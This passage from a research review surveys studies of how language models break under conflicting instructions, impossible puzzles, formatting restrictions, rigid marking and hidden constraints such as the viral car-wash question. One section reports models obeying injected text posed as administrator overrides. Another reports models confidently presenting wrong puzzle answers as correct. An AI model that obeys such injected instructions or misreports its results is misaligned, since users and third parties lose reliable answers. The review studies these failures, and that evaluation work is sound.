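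Another 600 of Golsefid's questions kept the original problem and added instructions that conflicted with it. The mildest were tentative suggestions. Stronger ones were hints at the wrong operation or commands to disregard something, and the strongest were presented as coming from an administrator who could override the task. The correct answer was always the answer to the original problem.

All four models did worse on these questions. Golsefid's scores give more weight to questions whose text she changed more:

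| Model | Original problems | Conflicting instructions |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.0% | 87.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3% | 74.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.3% | 69.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | 72.3% | 56.1% |

She also recorded the mildest level at which each model's accuracy fell below 80% of its score on the original problems. GPT-4o mini fell below that line at the second of five levels, Phi-4-mini at the fourth, and o4-mini and Gemini only at the fifth. Someone who learned how much contradiction one of these models tolerates could not assume the same of another.

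It is debatable how many of these cases are errors. If a user sets a problem and then writes "ignore that", it is sensible for the chatbot to comply. Obeying the extra text is more clearly an error when it comes from a web page or document the chatbot is reading, because its author has no authority over the task. Golsefid's test puts everything in one message, so it cannot distinguish obeying the user from being misled by someone else's text.

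Other changes had much less effect. When Golsefid paraphrased the problems, introduced typing errors, changed the layout or added irrelevant sentences, o4-mini stayed above 96% and Gemini above 91%. GPT-4o mini fell to 68% with irrelevant sentences. These results agree with the Nature study's finding that better models are less sensitive to wording, and suggest that the sensitivity to irrelevant details that Mirzadeh and colleagues reported had become much smaller in at least two models.

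### Attempting puzzles that are too hard

A question can have an answer that the model is unable to find. Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Knowing When to Quit* using Countdown puzzles, in which the player combines a set of numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The puzzles need almost no outside knowledge, and they get harder as the set grows. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to make 0.3 from 1, 5, 6, 8 and 9. After several attempts, it gave an expression that it claimed equalled 0.3, but the value was 0.6.

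The researchers gave puzzles with three to eight numbers to five open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.2. With ordinary prompts, the models almost never gave up, even when they were usually wrong. Only DeepSeek-V3.2 expressed any doubt, and it did so less than 1% of the time. When the prompt invited the models to give up, DeepSeek-V3.2 and the largest Qwen3 model, from Alibaba, did so more often, but gpt-oss-120b still never did.

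In 57% to 68% of the failures, the reasoning looked coherent but contained a mistake, such as using a number twice. In most of the others, the model proposed new combinations without stopping. As the puzzles got harder, obvious repetition became less common and plausible-looking mistakes became more common, so the failures also became harder to spot.

Guan and colleagues also checked whether Qwen3-32B refused the right puzzles. They gave it each puzzle several times and counted a puzzle as solvable for the model if it succeeded more than half the time. The model wrongly attempted an unsolvable puzzle in 20% of cases and wrongly refused a solvable one in 3.4%. It refused all of the few easy puzzles it could not solve. Among the hardest puzzles, it refused only 30% of those it could not solve and also refused 10% of those it could. Asking a model to be more modest therefore also makes it give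 up on some questions it would have answered correctly.

The usual way of rewarding a model in reasoning training helps to explain the reluctance to refuse. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or a refusal earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is p, attempting the question earns p points on average, so guessing is never worse than refusing. Guan and colleagues instead gave −1 for a wrong answer and kept 0 for a refusal. An attempt then earns

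p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

points on average, which is better than refusing only if the model is right more than half the time. A penalty of 3 points would raise that threshold to 75%.

A reward for refusing does little if the model never refuses during training. The researchers therefore took failed attempts and replaced the final answer with an admission of failure and a summary of what the model had tried. They trained two smaller Qwen3 models on these examples along with the original attempts. Their measure of futile reasoning, the share of failures in which the model gives a wrong answer instead of refusing, fell from 65.5% to 7.0% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 78.6% to 1.0% in the 14-billion-parameter one. They report that the training did not reduce performance on Countdown or on Sudoku, which they had not used in training.

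This weakens the claim that tuning inevitably makes errors harder to predict. Zhou and colleagues had already suggested in 2024 that the effect was not inevitable, blaming developers' aims, including penalising answers that sound uncertain. But the Countdown remedy depends on a program that can mark every answer, and no such program exists for many everyday questions.

### Banning a comma or the word "the"

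Tuning can also make the quality of an answer depend on details that seem unrelated to it. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) asked seven tuned models 40 questions that call for a long explanation or advice, then repeated the questions with a small restriction, such as a ban on commas, bullet points or the word "the". With commas banned, one answer from Llama 3.1 8B shrank from 685 tokens to 297.

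GPT-4o compared the answers side by side and rated how thoroughly each covered the topic. Averaged over eight restrictions, the models' ratings fell by 17% to 48%. The rating for GPT-4o mini, the only closed model, fell by 31%. Ten human evaluators who did not know which answer was which compared answers from three of the models and found similar losses. In a check on eight of the questions, the shorter answers kept only about half of the factual claims in the originals.

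The models could give fuller answers under the same restrictions. When the researchers let Llama write freely and then asked it to rewrite the answer without commas or without "the", it kept 96% of the original length, compared with 49% when it had the restriction from the start. They concluded that the models plan a shorter answer when they receive a restriction with the question. As further evidence, they could predict an answer's length from the model's internal activity before it wrote the first word. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the activity could reflect only the presence of a restriction in the prompt, and restrictions usually lead to shorter answers.

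To find out whether tuning was responsible, they gave the same restrictions to the base versions of three models. The table shows GPT-4o's average ratings for thoroughness out of 10, without and with a restriction:

| Model | Tuned version | Base version |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 8.28 → 6.84 | 6.01 → 5.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.89 → 6.59 | 6.36 → 5.88 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.97 → 4.66 | 5.82 → 6.23 |

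The tuned versions' scores fell much more, so tuning introduced a new sensitivity, but those scores were also higher to begin with. Even with a restriction, the tuned Mistral and Llama models scored higher than their base versions did, and only the tuned Qwen model scored lower, although ratings from separate side-by-side comparisons are only roughly comparable. Base models are also less likely to follow instructions, and a ban on commas wouldn't lead a model to write less if the model ignores it.

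Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found that a larger model was no safer. Llama 3.3 70B lost 35%, while Llama 3.1 8B lost 26%. The two models are from different versions of Llama, so size may not explain the difference. All the models they tested were well behind the leading systems of 2026.

Few users forbid commas, but companies often put similar restrictions in a system prompt. When the researchers told Qwen 2.5 7B to leave out openings such as "Certainly!", its average answer shrank from 448 words to 113 and its thoroughness rating fell by 40%. Asking for a professional tone lowered the rating by 20%.

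A user would have trouble noticing this, because the shorter answers were usually accurate and well written. The restrictions seemed to reduce quality by only 3.5% when GPT-4o mini rated Llama's answers one at a time, but when it saw the restricted and unrestricted answers together, it rated the restricted ones 23% less thorough.

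## The view that tests exaggerate brittleness

The loss of quality that Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues measured depended heavily on how GPT-4o mini compared the answers. Some researchers argue that much of the evidence for brittleness similarly depends on the method of measurement. A model may answer a reworded question correctly and get no credit because the marking is too rigid. Testers may also assume that people would do well on the same questions, or write questions that would mislead almost anyone.

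### Correct answers marked wrong

Large tests need a program to mark the answers, and a simple program can mark down a correct answer because of its wording. Suppose the official answer to a question about a story is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years". A common rule scores answers by the words they share with the official one. Only "years" matches, so the model gets 0.5 instead of 1. If the model writes numbers as digits under one version of the prompt and as words under another, it gets different scores for the same answer.

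Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, measured how much prompt sensitivity comes from the way answers are marked. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. Four of the models were small and open-weight: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Ministral 8B. The others were GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The multiple-choice templates varied the instructions, the labels on the options and the requested form of the answer. One included an instruction to answer with a sentence beginning "I have chosen option", while another just ended with "Response:".

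A common way to mark multiple-choice questions is to take the option letter the model rates most probable as the next piece of text, without having it write an answer. But a model that is about to write "I have chosen option B" may give every bare letter a tiny probability, and the highest may not be B's. Hua and colleagues compared this method with having Gemini 2.0 Flash read each written answer and decide whether it matched the official one.

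On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy under the usual method ranged across the templates from 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options, to 90%. With the judge, it averaged 90%, and the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 percentage points to half a point. For the older Llama 2, the standard deviation fell from 14 points to just under two. Hua and colleagues concluded that most of the variation had come from the marking, in older models as well as newer ones, so the newer models had not cured an earlier weakness.

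They also checked whether the templates changed the ranking of the models. In the table, 1 means every template gives the same ranking, and 0 means one template's ranking does not help predict another's. The last column comes from a separate check in which three students marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Ranking agreement, usual marking | Ranking agreement, judge | Questions right with some templates and wrong with others |
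|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 14% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 20% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 48% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 34% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 32% |
| SimpleQA | no standard method | 0.81 | 12% |

On MATH, the usual marking program already recognises equivalent expressions, and using a language-model judge made almost no difference. Fair marking therefore doesn't always require a language model.

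The last column weakens the researchers' conclusion. Across all six benchmarks, 27% of the questions switched between right and wrong when the template changed, even when people marked the answers. The average score can stay the same despite these switches. On a ten-question test, a model that gets questions 1 to 9 right with one template and questions 2 to 10 right with another scores 90% both times. The equal scores are reassuring for someone comparing models, but less so for a user who needs the answer to question 1, which the model gets wrong with the second template.

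Some of these changes have other explanations. GPQA Diamond's science questions are very difficult, and a small model such as Gemma 2 may be guessing at many of them. The MATH templates differed in their worked examples as well as their wording.

Judges can make mistakes too, but recent evidence suggests that the choice of judge matters little when there is an official answer to check against. In *Puzzling-Bench*, Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026) marked answers to human-written puzzles first by exact matching and then with a language model. Three judges from two model families agreed on 95% to 97% of verdicts, and switching judges changed no model's score by more than 1.6 percentage points.

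### Effects that remain in Brittlebench

For *Brittlebench*, researchers at Meta and two universities tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, on six multiple-choice benchmarks. They changed the text in several ways and recorded the worst result for each kind of change. The table gives the loss in percentage points for five of the eight models.

| Model | Typing errors, odd spacing or missing words | Extra characters around the prompt | Added persona, emotional appeal or explanation | Paraphrase |
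|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Ordinary paraphrase had little effect on any of these models except GPT-5, which the team ran with minimal reasoning. The changes that hurt every model were harsher than most users' mistakes. The typing-error setting altered about half the words, and Opus lost the most when the program inserted random runs of up to ten spaces. People and GPT-5 checked these changes and found that they almost never removed information needed for the answer.

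Rigid marking probably explains some of the largest drops in score. The marking program counted an answer only if the model put the option letter inside a special tag. When the prompt included worked examples, Llama 3.1 8B scored 33.1% on the original text and 10.7% on the same text in quotation marks. Guessing would usually earn at least 20%, so the program probably failed to find a usable answer in many of the replies.

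The scores on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, look suspicious for the same reason. Qwen3 32B answered only 65% of the unaltered questions correctly and Llama 3.3 70B only 54%, although the much smaller Phi-3-mini had done far better in Mirzadeh and colleagues' study, which gave the models worked examples. Adding a persona or other extra text raised Llama's score by about 12 points, perhaps by leading it to write answers in a form the scoring program could read.

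In a programming test, altering words cut Qwen3 32B's score from 37% to under 1%. The model had copied the altered words into its code, which then wouldn't run. That is a failure for anyone who needs working code, but it isn't evidence that the model misunderstood the problem.

One comparison leaves out unreadable answers. In it, typing errors, missing minor words or extra spaces lowered Opus 4.5's accuracy by 2.8 points when it answered directly and by 2.4 points when it reasoned step by step. This small loss is therefore the study's best evidence that a leading model of late 2025 was sensitive to the text itself.

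Brittlebench also estimates how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the versions of a question and how much from the questions themselves. With Y equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, D standing for the question and P for the version of it, the formula is

Var(Y) = Var<sub>D</sub>(E<sub>P</sub>[Y | D]) + E<sub>D</sub>[Var<sub>P</sub>(Y | D)].

The first term measures how much average accuracy differs between questions, and the second measures how much correctness varies between versions of the same question. If a model answers one question correctly in all ten versions and another in five of ten, the first term is 0.0625 and the second is 0.125. The brittleness score is the second term's share of the total, which is two thirds in this example. The score was about half for most of the open-weight models and over a quarter for Opus and GPT-5, whose total variation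 was smaller.

But the team ran each version only once. A model that answers the second question correctly half the time, whatever the wording, could produce the same figures. The researchers therefore call their estimate an upper bound on the effect of wording.

### Two paraphrase studies from 2025

The small losses that Brittlebench found from paraphrasing seem to conflict with two earlier studies. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, each in its original wording and in five paraphrases by GPT-4o mini. On average, a model gave more than one answer to 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Most models were also less accurate on the paraphrases. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, 28 of the 34 scored lower.

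The ranking of Lunardi and colleagues' 34 models hardly changed. In Brittlebench, by contrast, a single change to the text altered the order of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. The results are compatible, because even a swap between two nearly equal models counts as a change in order, while the scores of Lunardi and colleagues' models ranged from near chance to 87%.

Their marking was also rigid. They told the models to reply with only the number of an option and took the most probable token as the answer. Four models got identical scores on all six benchmarks, each close to 25%, as would happen if they chose the same option every time. A model that does this is perfectly consistent but no more accurate than guessing, which may help to explain why the more accurate of the smaller models tended to be less consistent. Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, accuracy and consistency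 rose together.

Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, found that two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and Qwen2.5, scored 6 to 10 percentage points lower on paraphrased school science questions than on the originals. Each model answered questions that the other had paraphrased. Navarro Carranza acknowledges that some paraphrases added or left out information and that the strict answer format seemed to cause some errors. The study therefore can't show how much of the loss came from wording alone.

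Together, these studies support part of the case against the tests. The marking method can shift scores by tens of points for reasons that have little to do with what a model knows. Under fairer marking, average losses are smaller and come mainly from badly garbled text, but the outcome still depends on the prompt for a larger number of individual questions.

### A diagnosis that changes with the wording

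Small average losses can still matter in medicine. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) describes a 72-year-old smoker with a cough, shortness of breath, wheezing and a barrel chest. The model had to choose a diagnosis and explain it, using two specified labels in its answer. With the original prompt, it correctly chose chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. With different vocabulary, it made the same diagnosis but used the wrong labels. With different sentence structure, it chose pulmonary edema, which is fluid in the lungs.

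A strict scoring program could count both altered replies as failures, but only the second would mislead a doctor. Scoring based on meaning would allow the wrong labels and still count the wrong diagnosis as a failure.

The study is weak evidence of how often this happens. Alkaeed used 100 samples for each kind of change and tested old models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. The share of valid responses fell from 98–99% to 93–95% after structural changes. Also, not all the rewordings were accurate. One example replaces "auscultation" (listening to sounds inside the body) with "stethoscope", the instrument used for it.

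Alkaeed also scored answers by their similarity to a reference text, but warns that such scores can miss a negation or the stage of a disease. "The patient has pneumonia" and "the patient does not have pneumonia" share most of their words. Poor scoring can therefore hide brittleness as well as exaggerate it.

### People fail trick questions too

People also get trick questions wrong, including the one about the car wash. Whether a model's mistake is a sign of inhuman reasoning depends on how people do on the same questions. *BrainBench* (2026) contains 100 questions designed to be "trivially easy for humans", three of which all eight Claude and GPT models got wrong in every run. But it has no formal human baseline, so the size of the gap between people and models is unknown.

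Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, show how much the human baseline can depend on test conditions. They repeated an earlier comparison in which people had scored about 90% on short comprehension questions and language models had scored lower. Of the 120 people in the new study, those who could look back at the text scored 85%, and those who couldn't scored 73%. GPT-4 scored 81% and OpenAI's later o1 model scored 100%.

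Goldberg and colleagues consider the version without rereading more natural, but a language model can draw on the whole prompt while it answers, so people who can reread are arguably the fairer comparison. GPT-4 scored higher than one group and lower than the other, while o1 scored higher than both. Two people also re-marked the models' longer answers from the original study and judged that 25% had been marked harshly or incorrectly.

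People and models can make the same kinds of mistake. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) tested both on logic problems that varied in subject matter. One example argues that all students read and some people who read are professors, so some students are professors. The conclusion does not follow, because the professors who read might all be non-students. The argument is just as invalid if "professors" is replaced with "people who write essays", but people are more likely to accept it because the conclusion is believable. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, showed the same bias.

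A harder problem uses four cards showing D, F, 3 and 7. The rule is that any card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Testing the rule requires turning over the D and the 7, since a D behind the 7 would break it. Many people choose the 3, although nothing behind it could break the rule. Lampinen and colleagues' human participants did no better than chance overall, and the models generally did better. Both humans and models tended to do better when the rule concerned a familiar situation, such as checking who is old enough to drink alcohol.

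Deliberately misleading puzzles can be hard for people too. In *LLMs as Deceptive Agents* (2025), 63 people solved 96.4% of the puzzles a language model wrote from a plain prompt, but only 27.4% of those it wrote from a prompt that gave it an adversarial role.

Testing people on the same questions can also confirm that models are behind. In *Can LLMs Solve My Grandma's Riddle?* (2025), people got 83% on multiple-choice versions of traditional Bangla riddles, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got 56%. Mistakes that people also make still matter, because someone who consults a chatbot about a problem they find confusing gains little if it makes the same mistake.

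### Details that seem to matter

In conversation, people usually mention things because they are relevant, and the irrelevant clauses in Mirzadeh and colleagues' questions exploit this expectation. On this argument, a model that subtracts the five small kiwis has tried to make sense of a detail that seems important because the question includes it.

Goldberg and colleagues similarly object that the comprehension questions they repeated present irrelevant information as if it were the point. One item states that Mary kissed Cleo and Alice, then asks, "In this context, was Mary kissed?" The official answer is no, but people often return a kiss, and the words "in this context" invite the reader to consider that. Actions that are often returned appeared in 40% of the items, and both people and several models made more mistakes on those items.

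The argument is stronger for Mary than for the kiwis, since a reader can reasonably infer that someone kissed her back. Real requests also contain irrelevant details, because the person asking often doesn't know which ones matter. A patient may describe three symptoms when only one is connected to the illness. Some models can ignore such details, as o4-mini did in Golsefid's test.

Testers could measure the effect of the expectation that every detail matters by adding a line saying that some may be irrelevant. If the errors disappear, the model could do the calculation but had treated an irrelevant detail as relevant. This explanation becomes less likely if the errors remain.

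### What a fair test needs

A fair test should run each version of a question several times to separate random errors from the effects of wording. It should grade answers on their meaning and report formatting mistakes separately, and people should check a sample of the grades. The dispute over Apple's later study of puzzles is also partly about how to score answers.

People should answer the same questions as the models under stated conditions, including the time limit and whether they can reread the text. The test also needs a control version that keeps the form of the question but removes the suspected difficulty. For a logic problem, the control could replace a believable conclusion with nonsense words, as Lampinen and colleagues did. For the car wash question, the control would be a version in which the car doesn't have to be at the destination.

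Few studies do all of this. Hua and colleagues scored answers by meaning but used people only to mark answers, not to attempt the questions. Nezhurina and colleagues used both repeated runs and controls for the Alice question, although the controls left one step untested. One obstacle is the work involved. Testing one question and its control in 12 wordings, with ten runs of each, takes 240 answers from every model, and the human baseline requires recruiting people as well.

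## What the car wash question shows about hidden constraints

On 15 February 2026, a Mastodon user who posts as Kévin told four chatbots, "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away," and asked whether to walk or drive. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* reports that Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

The post drew 943 comments on the forum Hacker News. Some commenters connected it with the frame problem, which AI researchers have discussed since 1969. Any everyday question leaves many facts unstated, and a system has to work out which of them matter. Here the location of the car matters, but not its colour or the price of the wash.

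### Opper's test of 53 models

Four days later, Opper, a company that sells developers access to many companies' models through a gateway, published a larger test. Its post ends by promoting Opper's tools for giving models more context. In the post, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich describes sending Kévin's question through the gateway's API with no system prompt. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason.

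On a single try, 11 of the 53 models gave the correct answer, to drive. Over ten tries, only five were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Another 15 were right at least once, and 33 were never right.

The number of models that passed the single try was typical, since the models' success rates over ten tries add up to an expected 10.6 correct models per try. But luck affected which models passed. Perplexity's Sonar was right on the single try and then wrong on all ten later tries, while GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Zhipu, was wrong at first and then right on six of the ten.

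Some of the correct answers were given for reasons unrelated to getting the car to the car wash. Sonar first recommended driving because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them supposedly pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. In the later tries it repeated this argument but concluded that the user should walk.

Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, but its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were never right. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small older model, had a perfect score, while the larger and newer Gemini 2.5 Pro was right four times. This is only weak evidence against the view that each generation fixes its predecessor's failures, because Opper used every provider's default settings, which may allow one model more reasoning than another. A model that always recommends driving would also get a perfect score on this question.

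### Whether people get it right

Wunderlich also reports a human baseline. Rapidata, a company that collects human feedback, put the question to 10,000 people with the same two options, and 71.5% chose to drive. Only seven of the 53 models beat that rate over ten tries.

With so many participants, the sampling error is under one percentage point. Some people may have answered carelessly, but that alone probably doesn't explain the result. If everyone who read the question had chosen to drive, 57% of the participants would have had to click at random to bring the result down to 71.5%. A good number of people probably chose walking after reading the question, which supports critics who say that testers overestimate how well people do on such questions.

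Wunderlich compares the human result with GPT-5's seven out of ten, but the human result is the share of people who chose correctly when asked once, while GPT-5's score is how often one model chose correctly in ten attempts.

The wording may be part of the problem. A reader could assume that the car is already at the car wash, or that the user is going there for some other reason. In MotorBiscuit's *The viral car wash test is exposing a hilarious blind spot*, a reporter got a correct answer from ChatGPT after changing the wording to "get my car washed". The reporter tried this only once, so chance could also explain the improvement.

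In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, IBM scientist Chris Hay says that the failing models are typically small or have their reasoning switched off. Opper's results partly support this. Grok-4.1 was right eight times out of ten with reasoning and never without it, but Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro failed every time even with reasoning. Marina Danilevsky, also an IBM scientist, sees the question as a test of how well a model guesses what the user intends, and is not surprised that a deliberately unclear question gets a poor answer.

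The failure also appeared in consumer products. In *The Carwash Test*, chorrocks put a similar question to nine AI systems in twenty runs, and roughly half of the systems failed. This version begins "My car is dirty" and never mentions wanting to wash it. A methodology page with the same title and wording gives each product and setting one try in a new chat window, so any single result could be luck. The operator's instructions also matter. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, a reasoning instruction that always worked by itself worked at most 30% of the time inside a long system prompt.

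### How the answer changes with distance

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the clearer wording "I want to get my car washed" and added that the car wash was near the user's home. They tested seven open-weight models at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they asked the models about a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is close. A model that accounted for the hidden constraint would recommend driving to the car wash at every distance and would change only its coffee shop advice as the distance changed.

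The models did not write their answers. The researchers measured how probable each model considered the words "walk" and "drive" as an immediate answer, and calculated

s = log P(walk) − log P(drive).

A positive score means that the model gives "walk" a higher probability than "drive", and a score of zero means that the two are equally probable. At a score of 4.9, for example, "walk" is about 134 times as probable as "drive".

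In every model, the car wash score fell gradually as the distance grew, much like the coffee shop score. The table lists scores for four of the seven models.

| Model | Score for coffee shop at 10 m | Score for car wash at 10 m | First distance at which it prefers driving to the coffee shop | First distance at which it prefers driving to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
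| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

The hidden constraint made all of these models less inclined to walk, but it reversed only weak preferences for walking. Qwen3-32B still preferred to walk to a car wash a kilometre away. GPT-OSS-120B preferred to drive even at 10 metres. At that distance, the constraint lowered its score by only 3.0 points, compared with 13.9 for Qwen3-4B, but its score was already close to zero without the constraint.

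This is good evidence for the sceptics, because it shows that a model can give the right answer without treating the car's presence as a requirement. A slightly stronger preference for walking would have led GPT-OSS-120B to the wrong answer. But the method measures only a model's first inclination, and a model that writes out its reasoning might notice the problem before it answers.

The results also depend on the test. GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving in all six of Li and colleagues' phrasings of the original question, but in Opper's test it answered "drive" only once in ten tries.

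For other hidden constraints, the shift was often large enough. In one comparison, the cheaper business could not provide the service the user needed, and five of six models rejected it at every price. In another, the user had to get a heavy purchase home, and four of the six models never recommended carrying it, however short the distance.

An earlier version of the paper claimed that the distance influenced the answer 8.7 to 38 times as much as the user's goal did. The researchers now treat that ratio only as a rough ranking, because the changes they compared were not equally drastic. They had changed the distance from 100 metres to 100 kilometres, but the goal only from washing the car to buying a coffee. When they replaced both with vaguer phrases, the goal influenced GPT-OSS-120B's answer about twice as much as the distance did.

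### Five types of hidden constraint

To test whether the problem extends beyond car washes, Li and colleagues wrote 500 everyday prompts and gave each to 14 models ten times. The misleading detail might be a closer, faster or cheaper option, or a business with a promising name. The table gives average accuracy on the basic scenarios for each type of constraint.

| Hidden constraint | Example | Correct answers |
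|---|---|---|
| Something has to be at the destination | The car has to be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| A step or opening time matters | The shop has already closed | 81.7% |
| The business has to offer the service | A petrol station may not repair tyres | 83.9% |
| The method has to be physically possible | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
| A precondition has to hold | A car with a flat tyre cannot be driven | 93.3% |

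Constraints of the car wash type were clearly the hardest. One possible reason is that questions of the other types often contain a clue to the difficulty, such as a sofa or a flat tyre. The car wash question mentions the car, but nothing in it draws attention to where the car is.

Scores on these presence constraints ranged from 29.4% for Meta's Llama 4 Scout to 91.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 scored 60.6%, slightly below the older GPT-5.2's 63.3%.

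In 19 scenarios written with three cue strengths, average accuracy rose as the cue weakened, from 70.0% with the strongest to 84.3% with the weakest. For the car wash, the strongest cue was "literally 50 meters from my front door" and the weakest was a distance of about two miles. The result agrees with the distance experiment.

The test also included versions without the hidden constraint, but these differed from the originals in other ways. In one, the user is going to the car wash counter to collect a gift card for a friend's birthday, whereas the original mentions a road trip the next day. Any of these differences could change the answer. Li and colleagues therefore use this test only to show how widely the problem occurs, and built a smaller one for closer comparisons.

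### Why a right answer can mislead

An adviser who always recommends driving would answer the car wash question correctly without considering where the car needs to be. The same adviser would get full marks on a test made up only of errands that require a car.

The smaller test therefore consists of 100 scenarios, each with a version in which the hidden constraint applies and one in which it does not. To invent an example, one version might describe a trip across the street to have new tyres fitted, and the other the same trip to order them. The two versions of each scenario differ in a single fact, and their lengths differ by no more than two words. If trained human raters did not prefer opposite choices in the two versions, the researchers rewrote or dropped the scenario.

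Selectivity is the share of answers that respect the constraint when it applies, minus the share that make the same choice when it does not:

S = P(constraint-respecting choice | constraint applies) − P(same choice | constraint removed).

The adviser who always recommends driving scores 1 − 1 = 0, and someone who flips a coin scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. A model scores 1 only if it always changes its choice in the right direction.

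Li and colleagues tested ten models in July 2026, nine through APIs and one on their own hardware. They used an empty system prompt, left each model's reasoning at the default setting and ran every version seven times. Claude Opus 4.6 made the constraint-respecting choice in 100% of answers when the constraint applied and in 18% when it did not. Its selectivity, the difference between these two rates, was 0.82.

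| | Constraint applies | Constraint removed | Selectivity | Presence scenarios only, constraint applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 11.7% | 0.88 | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3% | 16.7% | 0.83 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0% | 18.4% | 0.82 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.0% | 22.6% | 0.71 | 69% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.4% | 23.7% | 0.64 | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 30.6% | 0.61 | 47% |
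| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 39.4% | 0.41 | 28% |
| Human raters | 96.5% | 9.8% | 0.87 | not given |

Opus ranks highest in the first column, but three models had higher selectivity, including DeepSeek R1, which is not in the table. GPT-5.4 does better than GPT-OSS-120B in the first column but worse in the third. In 29 of the 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 usually made the constraint-respecting choice in both versions, much like the adviser who always recommends driving.

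Averaged over the ten models, 6% of answers missed a constraint that applied, while 22% respected one that did not. The first mistake is more serious, because someone who walks to have tyres fitted wastes the trip, while someone who drives across the street to order them wastes only a little fuel. Selectivity counts both mistakes equally, so it is better for judging whether a model responds to the constraint than for estimating how serious its mistakes are.

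DeepSeek V4 Pro and the human raters answered different sets of questions, so their scores are not directly comparable, even though they seem to match. The human figures in the table cover every scenario the raters judged, including those the researchers later rewrote or dropped. The models were given only the finished scenarios, which the researchers had kept because the raters agreed about them. The raters would score higher on those scenarios alone, partly because their own answers had decided which ones stayed in. A fair comparison would need new people to answer the finished scenarios.

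The breakdown by type gives some support to two opposing views. Anthropic's and Google's leading models of early 2026 made no errors on the 16 presence scenarios when the constraint applied, as optimists would expect. GPT-5.4 scored only 47% on this type, despite scoring 100% on each of the other four. This fits the concern that errors become harder to predict, because a user who had seen it deal correctly with heavy sofas and closed shops would have little reason to expect it to miss the need to bring the car.

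Most of GPT-5.4's errors were also systematic. It answered 85.3% of all the versions it received correctly on all seven tries, and 87.0% correctly on at least five. If its mistakes had been mostly random, the two figures would be much further apart.

GPT-5.4 might do better with more reasoning, but Li and colleagues did not vary how long the models reasoned. Some models may also have learned the viral question in training. A model that had only learned to recommend driving would over-apply the constraint more in presence scenarios than in others. The ten models did not do this on average, which is weak evidence against that explanation.

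### Requests that are impossible to carry out

In the car wash question, one of the two options works. But *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, July 2026) tested models on 1,145 requests in which nothing the user proposes can work, such as using a lighter 50 metres underwater, carrying water in a slotted spoon or buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain. Each request includes numbers that invite a calculation. A model passes only if it points out the problem and does not then give a plan or result that ignores it.

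Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of the 12 models, at 54.8%. GPT-5.5 scored 45.5% and MiniMax-M2.7 scored 8.8%. The more irrelevant numbers a request contained, the less often the models passed. Wu and colleagues call this salience bias, the tendency to focus on prominent details and overlook what the task requires.

These scores do not measure how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use, because the researchers tested draft requests on a strong reasoning model and kept versions it failed on. When the model recognised the problem in a naturally worded request, they rewrote the request to hide the problem better. They also give no human baseline, and people might find some of the requests just as misleading.

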